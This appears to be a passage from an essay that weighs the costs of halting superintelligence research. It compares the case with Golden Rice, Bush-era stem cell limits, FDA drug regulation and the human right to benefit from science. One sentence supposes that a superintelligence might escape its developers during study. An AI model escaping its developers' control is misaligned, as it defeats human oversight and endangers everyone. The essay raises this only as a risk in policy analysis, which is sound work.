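AI and Golden Rice differ most in how much harm they could do. If Golden Rice turned out to be bad for people, doctors could trace the illness and farmers could stop planting it. Its genes might spread into neighboring fields or wild rice and be hard to remove, but no serious person thinks it could end humanity. Suppose a ten-year delay did lead to the deaths of 6,400 Indian children a year, or 64,000 in total. A 0.0008% risk of killing everyone alive, which is less than one chance in 100,000, amounts to the same number of expected deaths. A restriction that removed even that small a risk would prevent more expected deaths than it caused. Golden Rice poses no such risk,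 so its opponents need to point to some other benefit of delay large enough to justify the deaths.

The evidence of danger is different too. The laureates could write that there had never been "a single confirmed case" of genetically modified food harming anyone's health, after people had been eating it for two decades. There is no comparable safety record for superintelligence, and many of the researchers who build AI are worried about it.

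People can also refuse Golden Rice. The grains are yellow, so a mother in Manila can recognize them and buy white rice instead. A court that bans the crop takes that choice away from her and protects hardly anyone else. She therefore has a better complaint about consent than most patients would have against a ban on superintelligence, because launching a superintelligence would expose people to the danger whether or not they wanted the cures.

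Someone can therefore think the Philippine ruling was a mistake and still support a ban on superintelligence. But they would be unwise to defend the ban with the court's reasoning. Experts disagree about the safety of many useful things, and if their disagreement were enough to justify banning a technology, it would justify banning Golden Rice as well as superintelligence.

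## Stem cell limits and slow drug approval

Nobody has worked out how much opponents of Golden Rice delayed it. Researchers have more carefully measured the losses caused by two American restrictions. One limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells from 2001 to 2009. The other has required companies since 1962 to prove that a new drug works before they sell it.

### What Bush's policy stopped

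Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's 200 or more cell types, so scientists hoped to use them to replace cells lost to disease. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. His method destroyed embryos a few days old, which some people regard as killing.

On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing embryonic stem cell lines, but not on lines made later. He said in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) that for the existing lines "the life and death decision has already been made". He counted more than 60 of them, but only about 21 became available to researchers. The policy didn't restrict private or state money. A scientist could make new lines with a donor's money if she kept that work in a separate laboratory from anything the federal government paid for.

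Whether Bush's policy was a restriction depends on the baseline. The government had never funded research on human embryonic stem cells, so the policy expanded funding compared with the past. But the Clinton administration had been preparing to fund the research without Bush's cutoff date, and most scientists measured their loss against that plan.

Both sides talked about lives. In *The President's Radio Address*, Bush (2001) himself said the cells might help people with diabetes, Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and spinal injuries. On the night of the announcement, Daniel Perry of the Alliance for Aging Research invoked "millions of Americans suffering from life threatening diseases" in *President Bush Fails Leadership Test on Stem Cell Research* (Perry, 2001). Campaigners later said the research might help 100 million Americans with illnesses. These figures count people who were ill, not people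 who would die because of the policy. In October 2004 the vice-presidential candidate John Edwards promised that if his side won, people like the paralyzed actor Christopher Reeve would walk again. More than twenty years later, no trial has shown that embryonic stem cells can make paralyzed people walk.

Opponents of the research counted embryos among the lives at stake. In *Bush Blocks Stem Cell Funding That Would Destroy Embryos*, O'Steen of the National Right to Life Committee mourned "those children that were killed" to make the existing lines. Someone who shares that view would say the policy prevented a death each time it kept a new line from being made.

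### How far American research fell behind

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how Bush's policy affected research. They counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, separating American papers from foreign ones. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also took off in the United States in 1998, and scientists thought it was about as important, but the policy didn't affect it. If Americans fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was probably the reason.

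American follow-on research did fall behind, to 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by the end of that period it was too small to distinguish from zero. Together, these shortfalls come to almost three years of American output.

Rich universities recovered first. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Researchers at the top 25 universities almost caught up after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then held up, which suggests some scientists got around the policy by working with people in countries with looser rules.

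The policy can't explain the whole fall. Research takes six months to a year to reach print, so many of the papers missing in 2001 would have come from work done before Bush spoke. Furman and colleagues suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election may have put scientists off. They also compared American research with the rest of the world's, which doesn't show how much the world lost overall. Their method also can't detect the completely new approach that came next and made the old one less necessary.

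### A way around the embryo

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University added four genes to mouse skin cells and turned them into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells. The following year, they and Thomson's group each did it with human cells. Scientists could now make such cells without destroying embryos.

Some of Bush's supporters said Yamanaka's discovery proved Bush right. Yamanaka did have moral qualms about using embryos, but he worked in Japan, outside the American rules, and he found his four genes by testing ones that matter in embryonic stem cells. So the restriction didn't produce the discovery that later reduced its harm. Anyone estimating that harm in 2001 could not have taken the discovery into account.

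President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009, and officials approved the first new lines for funding that December. Strong results in patients took much longer. In June 2025 the company Vertex reported on 12 people with severe type 1 diabetes who had received a full dose of insulin-producing cells grown from stem cells. A year after treatment, ten of them no longer needed to inject insulin. They did need drugs to suppress their immune systems, and one participant in the trial died of an infection.

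Two small trials in Parkinson's disease, published in April 2025, found that transplanted cells were safe and that some patients moved better. One used embryonic cells and the other Yamanaka's reprogrammed cells. Japan conditionally approved the second treatment in early 2026, although only seven patients had received it in the trial.

The histories of these treatments make it hard to blame the policy for any death. The diabetes treatment grew out of Douglas Melton's work at Harvard, where he made his own cell lines with private money because the government wouldn't pay for them. The embryonic treatment for Parkinson's came from one of Thomson's 1998 lines, which was eligible for federal funding throughout, and the Japanese treatment didn't use embryos.

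The policy may still have slowed Melton down, since he had to raise money and equip a separate laboratory. If it delayed the diabetes treatment by the full three years of lost output, the people who lost were mostly later patients, as they would be with a halt to AI. Few of them were among the patients Perry had in mind in 2001, and nobody can name them. Some may not have been born when Bush made his announcement.

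### Two ways to get a drug wrong

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can err by approving a new drug that is useless or harmful, or by rejecting or delaying one that works. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that officials fear the first mistake far more because newspapers write about its victims, while those who die from the second lie in "an invisible graveyard".

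The people who die because a drug is delayed are invisible partly because even their own doctors can't identify them. Suppose 50,000 people a year have a certain kind of heart attack and 5,000 of them die, and a new drug would reduce that to 4,000. Each year of delay then leads to 1,000 more deaths. But all 5,000 families lose a relative to a heart attack, and no test can show which of those patients the drug would have saved.

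The main argument for caution is the case of thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and more than 10,000 babies around the world had missing limbs or other severe defects before its makers withdrew it in 1961. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence and refused to approve it. Only a few American babies were affected, mostly through samples the company had given to doctors.

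Thousands of Americans born around 1961 have healthy arms and legs because Kelsey was cautious about thalidomide, and they don't know who they are either. People could see the harm she had prevented only because other countries had allowed the drug.

The same drug can illustrate both the harm slow approval does and the harm it prevents. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. The drug then turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Wardell was unlucky to have chosen practolol as his example, but he was right about the kind of drug, since similar ones without that side effect went on to save many heart patients.

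Tabarrok's argument about blame may not apply to superintelligence. Survivors can blame the officials who approve a bad drug, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame whoever had allowed it.

### What the 1962 law cost

Alarm over thalidomide led Congress to pass the 1962 drug amendments. Companies already had to show that a drug was safe. The amendments also required them to show that it worked, gave the FDA control over how they tested it, and removed the agency's 180-day deadline for a decision.

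Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 law, he modeled the years before it using the number of prescriptions people filled and their spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the later period, so he attributed the entire fall to the law.

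The model rests on only 15 years of data, and thalidomide might have made companies more careful whatever Congress did. A comparison with Britain partly tests this, because thalidomide did far more damage there. In 1960 and 1961 the United States got 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 it got only about half as many. This suggests that the American law caused the decline. Peltzman thought the comparison might understate the law's effect, since British companies also wanted to sell in America and might drop a drug that wasn't worth testing for the FDA.

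Peltzman used sales and the opinions of medical experts to assess whether the missing drugs would have been useful. He concluded that patients had lost much more by going without good drugs than they had saved by avoiding bad ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug spending.

That figure measures money, not deaths. The calculation also leaves out safety, so it excludes any benefit the law may have had in preventing another thalidomide disaster. But Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old law. Her success is a good argument for making companies prove that a drug is safe, but a weaker one for making them prove that it works, the requirement Peltzman objected to.

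### How much proof a deadly disease calls for

Regulators usually ask for a trial in which a useless drug would have no more than a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. A stricter limit lets through fewer useless drugs but makes trials larger and slower or rejects more effective ones. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which limit would do patients the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than usual.

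An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), also titled *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, shows where the difference comes from. They score each disease from 0 to 1 by how much death and disability it causes per patient. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the side effects of a typical treatment 0.07. For someone with pancreatic cancer, missing a drug that works is therefore about ten times as bad as taking one that doesn't, while for someone with prostate cancer it is slightly less bad.

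The calculation assumes that half of the drugs in trials work. If only one in ten did, about 72% of the drugs approved at a 27.9% threshold would be useless, though the method would then give a stricter threshold. The FDA has recently moved some way toward this kind of reasoning. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses the agency's draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which let researchers combine a trial's results with what they already knew.

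Accelerationists could fairly apply the same principle to AI. If 170,000 people die every day, it seems wrong to demand as much proof of safety from AI as from a new hay fever pill. But in Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, the harm from approving a bad drug and the harm from rejecting a good one both fall on people who have the disease. They estimate that about 23,000 Americans have pancreatic cancer, and by their scoring, a drug that cured all of them would do as much good as saving about 16,000 lives. If releasing that drug also carried a one-in-19,000 chance of killing every American, the expected deaths would cancel out the benefit. A superintelligence might cure far more diseases than one, so it could justify a larger risk, but the calculation would have to include everyone it endangered.

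### Whose life the patient risks

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan thinks regulators shouldn't make this decision at all. In Cato Unbound's *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017), she starts from the rule that doctors may not treat a patient without her consent, even to save her life. The rule exists because patients know their own interests best and have rights over their own bodies. Flanigan argues that the same reasons entitle a patient to take a drug that regulators haven't approved. Officials may know how likely the drug is to harm her, but they aren't experts on whether the risk is worth taking, because that depends on what she values.

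She would let the FDA keep testing and certifying drugs, but not ban uncertified ones. She also argues that a government still restricts buyers' rights when it punishes only the seller, just as a law banning anyone from performing abortions would restrict women's rights even if it never threatened the women themselves.

Flanigan then makes an argument about consent that closely resembles the delay argument. A patient who takes a dangerous drug has agreed to the danger, but "no one consents to the dangers of drug regulation". Flanigan (2018), in *Responsibility and Regulation*, concludes that when patients die because they couldn't get a drug, the people who blocked their access are morally responsible. She counts policies that block access as killing people, not just letting them die.

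This is the best model for the consent claim because it explains why the two deaths differ. The patient who takes the drug chose the risk, but the one who dies waiting did not. Craig Klugman replies in *Often, Doctor Knows Best* (Cato Unbound, 2017) that some drugs harm people other than the one who takes them. Careless use of antibiotics, for example, breeds resistant bacteria that can infect other people. And if dying patients can buy an unproven drug, few will join a trial in which they might get a placebo, so later patients may never find out whether the drug works.

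For most drugs these effects are small, and someone with a few months to live has a strong case for being allowed to take an untested one. But Flanigan's argument works only because that patient mainly risks her own life. It doesn't support launching a superintelligence, because she can't consent to that risk for everyone else.

### A right to try to save your own life

In the 2007 Abigail Alliance case, an American appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, considered a narrower version of Flanigan's claim and refused to treat drug regulators as people who block a rescue. The Alliance is named after Abigail Burroughs, a student who died of cancer in 2001, at 21, after trying to get an experimental drug called cetuximab. The FDA later approved it for her kind of cancer. Her case is about as close as anyone has come to naming a victim of delay, but what she lost is still uncertain. In a later trial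 of patients whose head and neck cancer had returned or spread, adding cetuximab to chemotherapy raised typical survival from about seven months to ten.

The Alliance sought access only to drugs that had passed the first stage of testing, and only for dying patients with no approved treatment left. In 2006, a majority of a three-judge panel agreed that the Constitution protected such access. The full court reversed that decision by eight votes to two, SCOTUSblog reported. To count as a fundamental right, access to these drugs had to be "deeply rooted" in American history. The Alliance pointed out that the government hadn't required drugs to be effective until 1962. The full court's majority answered that colonies and states had regulated dangerous drugs since 1736, and that an absence of regulation doesn't create a right. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, drivers could claim a right to ignore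 speed limits because the limits are fairly recent.

The majority also thought a drug couldn't be "necessary" to save a patient when nobody had shown that it worked. Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, said this confused what is necessary with what is sufficient. A driver heading for a cliff needs to press the brake, even though he can't know whether the car will stop in time. She is right about the logic, and her point also applies to AI, which may be necessary for some patients' survival even if nobody can promise that it would save them.

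But her reasoning wouldn't give those patients a right to have someone build it. She accepted that the government could override the right if it had a strong enough reason, and a danger to everyone else is one of the strongest reasons it could have. The old cases she cites also don't extend to endangering bystanders. One from 1609 allowed passengers in a storm to throw another man's goods overboard to save their lives, but it didn't extend that permission to throwing people overboard.

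The majority left the question to elected politicians, and in 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets dying patients ask companies directly for drugs that have passed the first stage of testing. Few patients have used it, partly because companies don't have to agree. The law gave patients the permission that the Alliance had wanted from the courts, but it couldn't guarantee that they would get a drug or that the drug would work.

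### What researchers could compare

Nobody has a reliable total for the lives lost to either restriction. Furman and colleagues counted papers, and Peltzman counted drugs and money. Converting those numbers to deaths would take further guesses about which papers would have led to treatments and which missing drugs would have saved lives. The estimates are still far better than the campaigners' figure of 100 million patients, because they compare what happened under the restriction with cases it didn't cover.

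The stem cell figures are probably a poor guide to how much would be lost by banning advanced AI. Bush withheld federal funding, and within a few years scientists had found other funders. AI researchers could not get around a law with prison terms that way, so the shortfall in research could be larger and might not shrink with time.

The harm from a global ban would also be harder to measure. If only the United States stopped, economists could compare its new medicines with those of countries that continued, as Peltzman did with Britain. Under a global ban, there would be no such country. After ten years, supporters could say the ban had done almost no harm and opponents could say it had caused 600 million deaths, and neither side could test its claim that way.

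## The human right to benefit from science

The American judges who refused dying patients a right to untested drugs looked for it in American history. International law seems a more promising source. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". If a ban on advanced AI violated that right, patients who died waiting for a cure would have a legal grievance as well as a moral one.

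### Which governments have promised it

The Declaration doesn't bind governments by itself, but the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) is a treaty and binds the more than 170 states that have ratified it. Those states recognize everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications" under Article 15(1)(b). The rest of the article commits them to developing and spreading science, respecting the freedom researchers need, and encouraging scientists to cooperate across borders.

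The United States signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so a patient couldn't use it to challenge the moratorium that Sanders and Casar proposed. China ratified it in 2001. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life, but China has only signed it. Scher and colleagues want these two countries to lead their ban, but neither has ratified both treaties.

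For decades hardly anyone used the right to science. Treatment Action Group (2020), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, notes that scholars call it "the forgotten human right". GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific breakthroughs, writes in *Reviving the Human Right to Science* that it is still "far from clear" which freedoms and responsibilities follow from the right.

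The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the 18 independent experts who monitor the Covenant, gives the fullest interpretation of the right in *General comment No. 25* (2020). The interpretation isn't binding, as Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, so its influence depends on whether governments and courts accept it as legitimate.

### More than access to medicine

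As the committee interprets the right, governments must give people access to the benefits of science without discrimination, and pay special attention to the poor. They must let researchers set their own aims and methods. They must also promote science, for example through funding and education, and protect people from the harm it can do.

Ordinary people also have a right to take part in decisions about the direction of science. The committee bases this partly on the French, Spanish and Russian texts of the Declaration, which use words meaning "participate" where the English text has "share".

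The committee discusses artificial intelligence together with robotics, genetic engineering and other new technologies. It expects AI to bring enormous gains in productivity and biotechnology to cure many diseases, but worries about unemployment and discrimination. It wants governments to expand the benefits while reducing the risks, and thinks only global regulation can manage such technologies effectively. It doesn't mention superintelligence or human extinction, but it calls for international agreements to prevent the most acute dangers from technology, such as nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons that use AI.

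### A patient's case against a moratorium

Suppose a country that has ratified the Covenant bans the training of more capable AI models, and a woman there with leukemia complains to the committee. Suppose also that her country is one of only about thirty that allow individuals to complain, which the United States and China do not.

Her lawyer could start with the duty to develop science. According to the committee, governments should ensure "that scientific progress happens" and should give priority in public spending to research on health, food and other basic needs. They must remove any limit on research that they can't justify, and there is a "strong presumption" against measures that set the right back. The ban is a law that stops researchers in the field that may help her most. The lawyer would conclude that the ban violates her rights unless the government can justify it.

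The argument from the right to benefit from science is better than the claim that the ban harms her, because the lawyer only has to show that the government obstructed science without a good reason. The lawyer doesn't have to prove that a cure was on its way, or that the ban rather than the leukemia killed her.

### Cures that nobody has found

The lawyer's argument depends on the right covering benefits that don't exist yet. The committee's examples of material benefits are "vaccinations, fertilizers, technological instruments and the like", all of which already exist. No government can owe a patient a drug that nobody has invented. But the Covenant refers to scientific *progress*, and the duty to develop science would be pointless if governments could halt it at its present level. The woman can therefore claim reasonable efforts but not a result, just as a pupil has a right to lessons but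 not to a pass in the exam.

That claim is fairly weak against a ban on one kind of research, because the committee gives governments wide discretion over how to fulfill the right. A government that stopped companies from training larger models but doubled its spending on cancer research could reasonably say it was still promoting progress. The researchers have the stronger complaint, because the ban restricts their freedom.

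The woman would have a much stronger case if the ban took away something doctors were already using. The committee counts ensuring access to applications critical to health among governments' core obligations, which they must meet first. A government that switched off the language model in the Nairobi clinics would have trouble justifying that decision. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids this problem because it lets people keep using existing models.

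### Whether a halt is a step backward

Article 2 of the Covenant lets governments fulfill these rights gradually, as long as they take steps toward doing so and use as much as they can of their available resources. Lawyers call this progressive realization. Governments are allowed time because a poor country can't build hospitals and laboratories right away. A rich country that deliberately stops its researchers seems to breach its duty under this rule, since it has the resources and refuses to let people use them.

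Whether this counts as moving backward depends on the baseline. Compared with last year, patients keep every treatment they had, but researchers lose a freedom. The committee's examples of backward steps include scrapping policies that are necessary for the development of science and changing the law in ways that reduce international collaboration. An AI moratorium could easily count as either.

The committee presumes against such steps but allows them in exceptional circumstances if they are necessary and proportionate, and if the government protects disadvantaged people from bearing too much of the burden. It refers to its earlier statement on austerity, so it was probably thinking of governments that cut budgets in a financial crisis. If a budget deficit can count as an exceptional circumstance, a serious danger to everyone's life surely can too.

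The committee adds that such measures should last only as long as necessary. This counts against a treaty with no end date, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want, unless its members regularly review whether the danger remains.

### When a government may limit the right

Article 4 of the Covenant allows a government to limit the rights in it only by law, only in ways that fit the nature of the right, and "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". The committee infers that a limit must also be proportionate, which means that its burden must not outweigh its benefit and that, if several measures could reasonably achieve the aim, the government must choose the least restrictive one.

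A published statute or a ratified treaty would meet the first condition, but a private agreement between a president and a few companies would not. Preventing mass death clearly promotes the general welfare. A ban on one line of research still permits most science, so it is probably compatible with the nature of the right.

Supporters of a ban would find it harder to show that nothing milder would work. The limits that Altman and Brockman propose would restrict research less than a ban, and Amodei's waiting periods would restrict it even less. The government could reply, as Westover does, that nobody yet knows how to show that a powerful model is safe, so licensing couldn't keep out the dangerous ones. But once researchers learn how to do this, licensing would achieve the same aim with less restriction, and the government would have to lift the ban. For the same reason, it would have to exempt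 a biology model like Evo 2 if inspectors could reliably tell it from a dangerous one.

Banning research into certain ideas needs even more justification than banning large training runs, because the committee imposes a "strict burden of justification" on any limit to the content of research. A cap on computing power restricts the size of an experiment, whatever its subject. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to stop research into better algorithms, which would forbid scientists to explore certain ideas. They could reply that better algorithms would soon make the cap ineffective, but they would have to prove it.

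Whether the benefit of a halt justifies its burden depends on disputed numbers. If a five-year halt would result in 23 million deaths, as estimated earlier, one that lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would do more harm than good, and a judge could reasonably call it disproportionate. If it lowered the risk by two points, it would easily be proportionate. Few judges would want to choose between those figures, and most would probably defer to the government.

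Members of the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights also endorse the precautionary principle, which the Philippine court used against Golden Rice. They apply it to unacceptable harm, which includes harm that threatens human life, is "serious and effectively irreversible", or is unfair to present or future generations. Extinction fits all three descriptions. But as with Golden Rice, the principle also counts against a ban, because the committee applies it to any "action or policy", and a ban is a policy. The committee warns that precaution should not prevent beneficial progress.

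It applies precaution more broadly to the use of scientific results than to research itself. The distinction makes sense for a pesticide, which chemists can study in a sealed greenhouse before any farmer sprays it, but less sense for superintelligence, which might escape while its developers were still studying it.

### Embryos, genes and cannabis

Courts and UN bodies have dealt with earlier bans on new techniques, and patients have done better when the technique already worked.

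In 2000, Costa Rica's constitutional court effectively banned in vitro fertilization by striking down the rules that allowed it. Infertile couples took the country to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and won in 2012. The judges relied mainly on the rights to private life and to found a family, but they also cited the right to benefit from science. The couples were asking for an established treatment, which doctors elsewhere had by then used for more than thirty years.

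Two challenges to Italy's ban on research that destroys embryos have failed. Adelina Parrillo wanted to donate five frozen embryos to science after her partner died. The European Court of Human Rights, whose treaty contains no right to science, ruled against her in 2015. Another couple relied on Article 15 in a complaint to the UN committee about the ban. In 2019 the committee found that Italy had violated the woman's right to health, because a clinic had transferred an embryo to her uterus without her valid consent. But it rejected the complaint about research as insufficiently substantiated, so it never decided whether the ban violated the right to science.

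Some experts who take the right seriously have supported a halt. In 2015 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a moratorium on editing genes that children would inherit, at least until researchers had shown that the treatments were safe and effective. Legal scholars such as Andrea Boggio and Cesare Romano have argued that the right to science should guide the law on such editing, so governments would have to justify any ban.

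The UN committee's comments on drug research could be the most helpful to opponents of an AI moratorium. International treaties restrict research on substances such as cannabis, although there is good evidence that cannabis can treat some forms of epilepsy. The committee thinks governments classified some of these drugs as medically worthless on poor evidence. It considers a ban on such research a limit on the right to science, which therefore has to pass the Article 4 test, so a ban has to pass that test even if many countries agreed to it in a treaty. But the committee recommends that governments revise their drug policies regularly, not that they abandon drug control.

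### The duty to protect life

The right to life mostly supports restraint. The UN Human Rights Committee, a separate panel of experts, explains what that right requires in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*. Governments must protect people from "all reasonably foreseeable threats" to their lives, including threats from private companies, as long as the measures don't impose a disproportionate burden. A government can violate the right by leaving people in danger even if nobody dies. It must also regulate companies on its territory whose activities could foreseeably kill people abroad. On this view, American officials owe something to the farmer in Malawi when they decide what AI companies may do, although the United States has long denied that the treaty binds it outside its territory.

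The experts don't say how likely a threat has to be before it counts as reasonably foreseeable. Courts have given weight to expert warnings. In 1991 a report warned Turkish officials that methane could explode at a garbage dump next to a slum in Istanbul. The officials didn't fix the problem, and in 1993 an explosion there killed 39 people. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life. Prominent AI researchers have issued warnings too, but they disagree far more than engineers do about methane, and no superintelligence has existed yet.

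Patients can cite the same document, in which the UN Human Rights Committee lists AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria among the conditions that governments should address, and says people should get health care without delay. The Committee also accepts that a government can violate the right to life by failing to act.

But its language about disease is weaker. Governments should take "appropriate measures" against disease, and the diseases it names are ones doctors can already treat or prevent. Nothing in the document suggests that governments must permit all research that might lead to a new cure. This difference resembles Foot's distinction between interfering with people and withholding help.

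The same experts also think governments should not develop autonomous weapons that lack "human compassion and judgment" until someone has established that using them would respect the right to life. The Statement on Superintelligence likewise places the burden of proof on those who want to build the technology. This demand is easier to make of weapons, because delaying them would not delay a cure for diseases such as leukemia.

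### What UN experts have asked for

Between 2024 and 2026, experts who applied the right to benefit from science to AI mostly used it to ask for wider access and stricter control, not to oppose restraint. Xanthaki (2024), writing as the UN's independent expert on cultural rights, warns in *Right to participate in science* against using the right to justify projects that could endanger ecosystems or fundamental rights around the world. She wants governments to move from precaution to prevention as a danger becomes more certain, and to stop companies based in their territory from doing harm abroad.

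She also defends a right *not* to take part in science, with very few exceptions. Under this right, people may refuse a vaccine, withhold their data or decline an innovation that others call progress. They could not refuse the risk from a superintelligence in the same way.

In *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, Xanthaki (2025) urges governments to set limits on AI companies and never to let AI develop without human control. She recommends that everyone affected take part "in all matters relating to AI", including through free, prior and informed consent. Her concern is musicians and Indigenous communities whose work companies copy, not extinction. If she meant that every affected person could veto any decision about AI, this would lead to the stalemate that Hansson described.

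The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, warns in its *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) that unregulated AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. GESDA's *The Science Lens* comes closest to the argument against delay. It holds that the right to benefit from science requires governments to consider the opportunities science offers as well as its risks. That supports the claim that people must count the losses from a halt, but it doesn't make a halt unlawful.

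### Consent in the treaties

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wants society to use "informed, transparent and participatory public deliberation" to decide whether the risks of controversial research are acceptable. If the public has a right to help choose the direction of science, it should have a say in banning a technology as well as in launching one. The committee goes further for Indigenous peoples, and expects governments to seek their consent to any science policy that affects them. Taken literally, this would cover both a ban on superintelligence and a license to build it.

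The treaties' only relevant requirement of individual consent is in Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids medical or scientific experimentation on anyone without their free consent. An advocate of restraint could describe the launch of a superintelligence as an experiment on eight billion people. A court would probably find this far-fetched, since the drafters had in mind Nazi doctors' experiments on prisoners. Patients who wanted to challenge a ban would have an even weaker argument based on consent, because neither treaty requires a government to get anyone's consent before it restricts research.
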